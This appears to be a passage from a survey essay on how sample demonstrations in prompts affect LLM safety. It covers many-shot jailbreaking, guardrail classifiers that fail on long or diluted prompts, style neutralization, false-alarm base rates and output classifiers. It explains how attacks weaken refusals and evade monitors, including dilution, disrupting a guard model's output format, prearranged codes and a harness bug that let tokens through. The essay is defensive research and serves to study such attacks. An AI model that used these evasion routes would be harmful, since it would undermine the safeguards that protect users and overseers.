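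In the theory, the damage also depends on the length of the demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues say that refusals did more harm because they were longer. The one example they print of each type doesn't support this, since the refusal has 22 words and the harmless exchange has 25. For Qwen-7B and Llama-2-7B, the harmless exchanges did more damage than the refusals.

So the argument doesn't prove that demonstrations must help role prompts and harm task prompts. Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they call the mechanisms hypotheses and say that studying attention directly would give stronger confirmation.

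### Sample answers in a product's own prompt

Suppose a garden centre runs an assistant whose prompt contains a safety instruction and three sample answers about watering and opening hours. The samples may make the safety instruction work better or worse, depending on the model, so the builder has to test the complete prompt and not just the instruction. Nothing in this research suggests that the samples are dangerous in themselves.

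A basic test sends the same requests to the assistant with and without the samples. It should include harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill ants in a kitchen. Small differences could easily be chance, such as a gap of four points on 200 harmful requests with a safety rate near 95%. The test should use a reasoning mode if the product does.

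A safety instruction that describes the assistant's role is a reasonable first choice, because it did better than the task wording whenever the prompt included demonstrations. It is easy to try, though the evidence comes from one pair of prompts and small models.

Sample refusals have had mixed results. They can show the assistant how to decline politely in the shop's own style, and Wei and colleagues found that one or two helped against several attacks. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, three refusals often made a task prompt less effective. A builder who adds a sample refusal should check that it lowers the number of harmful answers.

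The order of the prompt matters more when users can paste long texts or supply earlier conversation turns. Hundreds of harmful demonstrations may then separate a safety instruction at the top from the reply. Repeating the instruction after the user's text is easy, and the results for late warnings and late refusals both support it. The builder should then run the harmless requests again, since nobody has published how warnings on both sides of the text affect ordinary users.

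## Can a system check demonstrations for manipulative tone?

Suppose a travel agency gives its assistant five sample answers, all breezy and full of exclamation marks. Four are about beaches and luggage. In the fifth, a customer asks whether a medical condition makes a long flight risky, and the assistant tells her not to worry. A program that scored the samples for breeziness would rate all five the same, even though the fifth question needed a cautious answer.

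A useful check has to separate a house style from examples of an assistant dropping its caution, and it can't do that from tone alone. No published study appears to have tested such a check on demonstrations, but researchers have tested several components that a developer could use to build one. The system would find the demonstrations, judge their content and framing, then pass, rewrite or block the prompt, and then check the model's reply.

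### Finding the demonstrations

When demonstrations arrive as earlier turns of a conversation, the system can detect where each one begins and ends, but it can verify that the exchange took place only if the provider has kept its own record to compare.

Pasted text is harder to check. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that many-shot jailbreaking works on models from several developers and doesn't depend on a particular prompt format. A search for fixed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" would therefore miss some attacks. It would also flag plenty of harmless text, such as a play, an interview or a support log that someone wants summarized.

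The amount of text that the check reads at once also matters. *SoK* (2025), a survey and evaluation of jailbreak guardrails, distinguishes between guardrails that judge single tokens, a whole input or output, or a whole session, and suggests that this choice may significantly affect how often they flag harmless prompts. Reading the whole session also helps with demonstrations, because one reckless answer could be a joke or a quotation, but forty in a row form a pattern that a check would miss if it read one message at a time.

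### Judging content in a very long prompt

A content check has to cover the sample answers as well as the questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reckless advice, the questions could be ordinary.

Most guardrails for this job are classifiers, often small language models fine-tuned to label a text safe or unsafe. Their developers have trained and tested them almost entirely on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested six of them on 320 many-shot prompts averaging about 26,000 words. The classifiers caught 73.6% of the prompts on average. Qwen3Guard in its strict setting caught every prompt, while Llama Guard 3 caught 75.0% and YuFeng-XGuard only 10.6%. The average fell from 93.3% on the shortest prompts to 39.4% on the longest.

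YuFeng-XGuard mostly failed because the demonstrations disrupted its output format, leaving it without a readable verdict for 88.1% of the prompts. The classifier is itself a language model, so it can pick up patterns from the samples it is checking. A system that held back every prompt with an unreadable verdict would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, though it might also hold back a company's harmless prompt with fifty samples. The problem may be specific to long runs of examples, or to this model. *SoK* tested guardrails on 203 prompts with injected instructions, and the guardrails didn't abandon their safety analysis to produce irrelevant output.

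Chen and colleagues improved detection by cutting the prompt into pieces of 64 to 512 words, running the classifier on each piece, and flagging the whole prompt if the classifier flagged any piece. All six classifiers then caught 100% of the many-shot prompts.

Another of their experiments shows why this helps. When they surrounded a harmful passage with more and more neutral Wikipedia text, up to about 32,000 words, average detection fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, it fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, not length. A prompt that mixes a few harmful demonstrations with many harmless ones, as some of Dai and Patel's do, should be harder to catch than one in which every demonstration is harmful.

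However, the many-shot test contained only attacks, so it didn't measure a false-alarm rate alongside the 100% figure. Every extra piece gives the classifier another chance to be wrong, and a 26,000-word prompt splits into about 102 pieces of 256 words. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, the system would flag about 10% of harmless prompts of that length. At 1% of pieces, it would flag about 64% of those prompts. Errors within the same prompt probably aren't independent, so the real figures could be lower.

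Chen and colleagues included harmless texts in their Wikipedia test, where splitting up the prompt raised a score that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms from 64.9 to 82.0. But they had already discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several guardrails flagged, which would keep false alarms low. A smaller test with real chats as the surrounding text is more encouraging. The score rose from 47.0 to 71.0, though it doesn't show false alarms separately.

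A filter that needs less compute measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. It suits attacks with garbled strings, but harmful demonstrations are usually fluent prose. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, such a filter lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench only from 63.5% to 56.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 39.5% to 35.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

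Framing can also mislead a classifier meant to judge content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports detection rates of 54% to 91% on prompts from public benchmarks, but only 3% to 50% on 145 new prompts written in professional language, such as that of business or research. The guardrails may have learned what well-known attacks look like. Some of the new prompts were borderline, so part of the gap may reflect uncertainty about what the guardrails should have flagged. All the prompts were requests, so a professional tone in a sample answer may not have the same effect.

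### Rewriting requests in neutral language

The tested method closest to a tone check also works on requests. Panda and Rai's "style neutralization" uses a second model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite each request in neutral language, with instructions to keep the meaning. The answering model sees only the rewritten version. The method doesn't need to detect manipulative tone, because it rewrites every request.

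On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 63.0% to 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 28.5% to 5.5% for Grok 4. These are the averages over all 16 models, calculated from the paper's figures:

| Collection | Original requests | Rewritten in eleven tones | Neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

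On HarmBench, neutralizing the requests brings the average rate back to roughly where it started, as one would hope. Some other results are harder to explain. Grok 4's rate after neutralizing is 5.5%, well below its 14.0% on the original requests, which had no added tone to remove. Three other models also ended up below their starting point on HarmBench, and all 16 did on JailbreakHub.

GPT-4.1 may have removed harmful content along with the tone, for example by making a request shorter and vaguer. Its instructions ask for short phrasing, and even their one worked example changes the meaning slightly by adding an explanation that the original lacks. On JailbreakHub, the neutralizer may instead have worked as intended. The dataset collects jailbreak prompts from real use, so some of the originals may already have contained manipulative wording that a neutralizer is supposed to remove.

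It matters little if a harmful request becomes vaguer, but if a harmless one does, the user gets an answer to a question they didn't quite ask. Panda and Rai report no results for harmless requests, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Each toned request probably had eleven chances to succeed, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the neutralized ones had as many. If they had only one, much of the drop could come from that difference in counting. On HarmBench, the neutralized average of 11.0% is higher than the rate for eight of the eleven single tones.

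Panda and Rai argue that the falls are causal evidence for the effect of style rather than paraphrasing. But neutralizing a request also paraphrases it, and they don't report a condition in which GPT-4.1 reworded each request but kept its tone, which they would need to separate the two effects.

GPT-4.1 also wrote the toned requests, neutralized them and judged the answers. In a check against human labels on 400 answers, it wrongly passed unethical answers in 6.0% of cases, which is about as large as Grok 4's whole neutralized rate. The instructions for neutralizing name the eleven tones used in the attacks, but a real attacker could choose a different one. Panda and Rai acknowledge that they didn't address attackers who adapt to the defence.

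They didn't apply the method to demonstrations either, and it may not transfer well. If the rewriting model keeps the meaning, a harmful sample answer will still be harmful, only in plainer language. The many-shot experiments show that sample answers that comply with harmful requests weaken refusals, and nothing in them suggests that a neutral tone would prevent this.

### How many flagged prompts would be manipulative?

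A developer who doesn't want to rewrite every prompt needs a check that picks out the suspicious ones. Because most prompts are harmless, even a fairly accurate check can be wrong about most of the prompts it flags.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts with demonstrations, and 100 of them (1%) are manipulative. If its check flags 90% of the manipulative prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 90 manipulative prompts and 495 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged prompts are manipulative.

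In general, if a share *p* of prompts is manipulative, and the check catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 0.1% of the prompts were manipulative, the same check would flag about 509 prompts, and 9 of them would be manipulative.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high compared with the rates of existing guardrails. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates between 0.1% and 2.2% for four guardrails on a set of harmless prompts. The next table applies those rates to the invented example, where the check still catches 90 of the 100 manipulative prompts.

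| Source of the false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 495 | 15% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | 218 | 29% |
| GuardrailAgent | 1.6% | 158 | 36% |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% | 59 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |

The last rows are probably too optimistic, because a guardrail that rarely flags anything may also miss more attacks. In one test in *GuardrailAgent*, with ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, the new system detected 93.9% of jailbreaks and the best of the other systems detected 72.0%. These guardrails look for harmful content and jailbreaks. Checking for manipulative tone would be harder, since a warm, urgent or flattering tone is common in harmless prompts.

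### Blocking, rewriting and legitimate strong tones

If the invented service blocked every flagged prompt, it would turn away 495 harmless users to stop 90 manipulative prompts. It would also tend to turn away the same kinds of harmless users each time.

A novelist may deliberately supply manipulative sample dialogue so that the model can write the next scene in the voice of a villain who flatters and threatens. In medicine, a nurse training tool might contain blunt answers about doses because hedged ones would be less useful. A frightened patient's tone carries information, and a reply should address the fear as well as the question. Customer service depends on warmth, reassurance and sometimes persuasion, which are close to the friendly tones that worked best in the experiments on requests.

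Rewriting demonstrations in a neutral tone can defeat their purpose, even though rewriting a request is often gentler than blocking it. A company includes sample answers so that the model will copy their manner, which a neutralizer would remove. The mistake is also harder to notice than a wrongly blocked request, because a blocked user gets an error message and can complain. A developer whose samples have lost their style may notice only that the assistant sounds flat, without knowing why.

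Rewriting is also a poor way to handle prompts that deserve a flag. If a sample answer complies with a harmful request, the system should remove the sample or block the prompt. If the content is harmless and only the tone is strong, there is no good evidence yet that the tone is dangerous enough to justify changing it. In Dai and Patel's tests, harmless demonstrations even strengthened refusals in two of the four models, so removing them could do some harm.

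Difficult cases like the travel agency's fifth sample are in between. The system could add the missing warning to the sample and leave its cheerful style alone. It could also accept the prompt and check the reply more strictly.

Another option is to send flagged prompts to a slower, more thorough check. If this second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 81 of the 90 manipulative prompts and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two checks' errors would probably overlap. If the first check wrongly flags a villain's speech, the second is likely to do the same unless it looks at something different, such as whether the prompt is for a novel.

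### Checking the reply as well

An output check can judge the model's reply without deciding what the demonstrations were for. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic system with one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. The output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate is too high. Sharma and colleagues say this mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. One likely reason is that the output classifier reads only the reply, so the demonstrations can't influence it directly the way they influenced YuFeng-XGuard.

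In automated tests, the protected system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that its developers had held back from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The tests combined many kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the system handles demonstrations. They also concerned chemical weapons, a subject with much clearer limits than bad travel advice. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

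On real Claude.ai traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. To limit unnecessary refusals, Sharma and colleagues listed permitted topics as well as forbidden ones and generated training examples for both. The permitted topics include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. A tone check could likewise include examples it should not flag, such as villains, blunt clinicians and exuberant salespeople.

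A reply in a prearranged code may look harmless to an output classifier that hasn't seen the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such a code. Output checks also depend on the surrounding software. During testing, one apparently successful attack relied on an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply.

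*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Anthropic's system with two-stage classifiers and with exchange classifiers, which judge the prompt and reply together. Reading the prompt gives an exchange classifier more context but also exposes it to the demonstrations, so it needs its own test on prompts full of examples.

The gain from an output check may look small if the input check has already caught most attacks. In *GuardrailAgent*'s test on ChatGLM3-6B, the output check raised detection only from 93.1% to 93.9%. To measure the output check properly, *GuardrailAgent* tested it separately on harmful replies to prompts that the input check had missed.

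Harm from a missing warning is difficult for any of these classifiers to detect, because "don't worry about it" contains no forbidden content. A developer could generate a second reply without the demonstrations and compare the two. If only the reply generated without them includes a warning, the demonstrations have probably changed more than the tone. This check would roughly double the cost of each reply it covers and is also untested.

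### An experiment on demonstrations

Researchers would first need to find out whether a tone check would have anything to catch. They could take one set of harmless demonstrations and one set that complies with harmful requests, and rewrite the answers in several tones, such as neutral, warm, flattering and brusque, while keeping the substance, length and order the same. People would then check that the rewriting had not removed any warnings or refusals, which may have happened when Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o restyle their samples.

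The researchers would then give safety-trained models different numbers of these demonstrations before a harmful request. They would measure the compliance rate, the attack success rate and the negative log-likelihood of fixed harmful answers. If tone affected none of these measures, a content check would be enough, and a tone check would only add false alarms.

If tone did matter, the next step would be to compare defences on the same prompts, with the same number of attempts for each:

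- no check
- a content check alone
- a content check and a rewrite in neutral language
- a content check and a rewrite that keeps the original tone

The last condition would show how much of any benefit comes from rewriting in general. Part of the test should use attackers who know how the check works and can adapt to it.

The harmless prompts would need as much care as the attacks. They should include real samples from fiction, medicine and customer service, and the researchers should record how often the system flags them and whether the model still writes in the intended style afterwards. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts, so reliably telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% would take a few thousand prompts for each version of the check.
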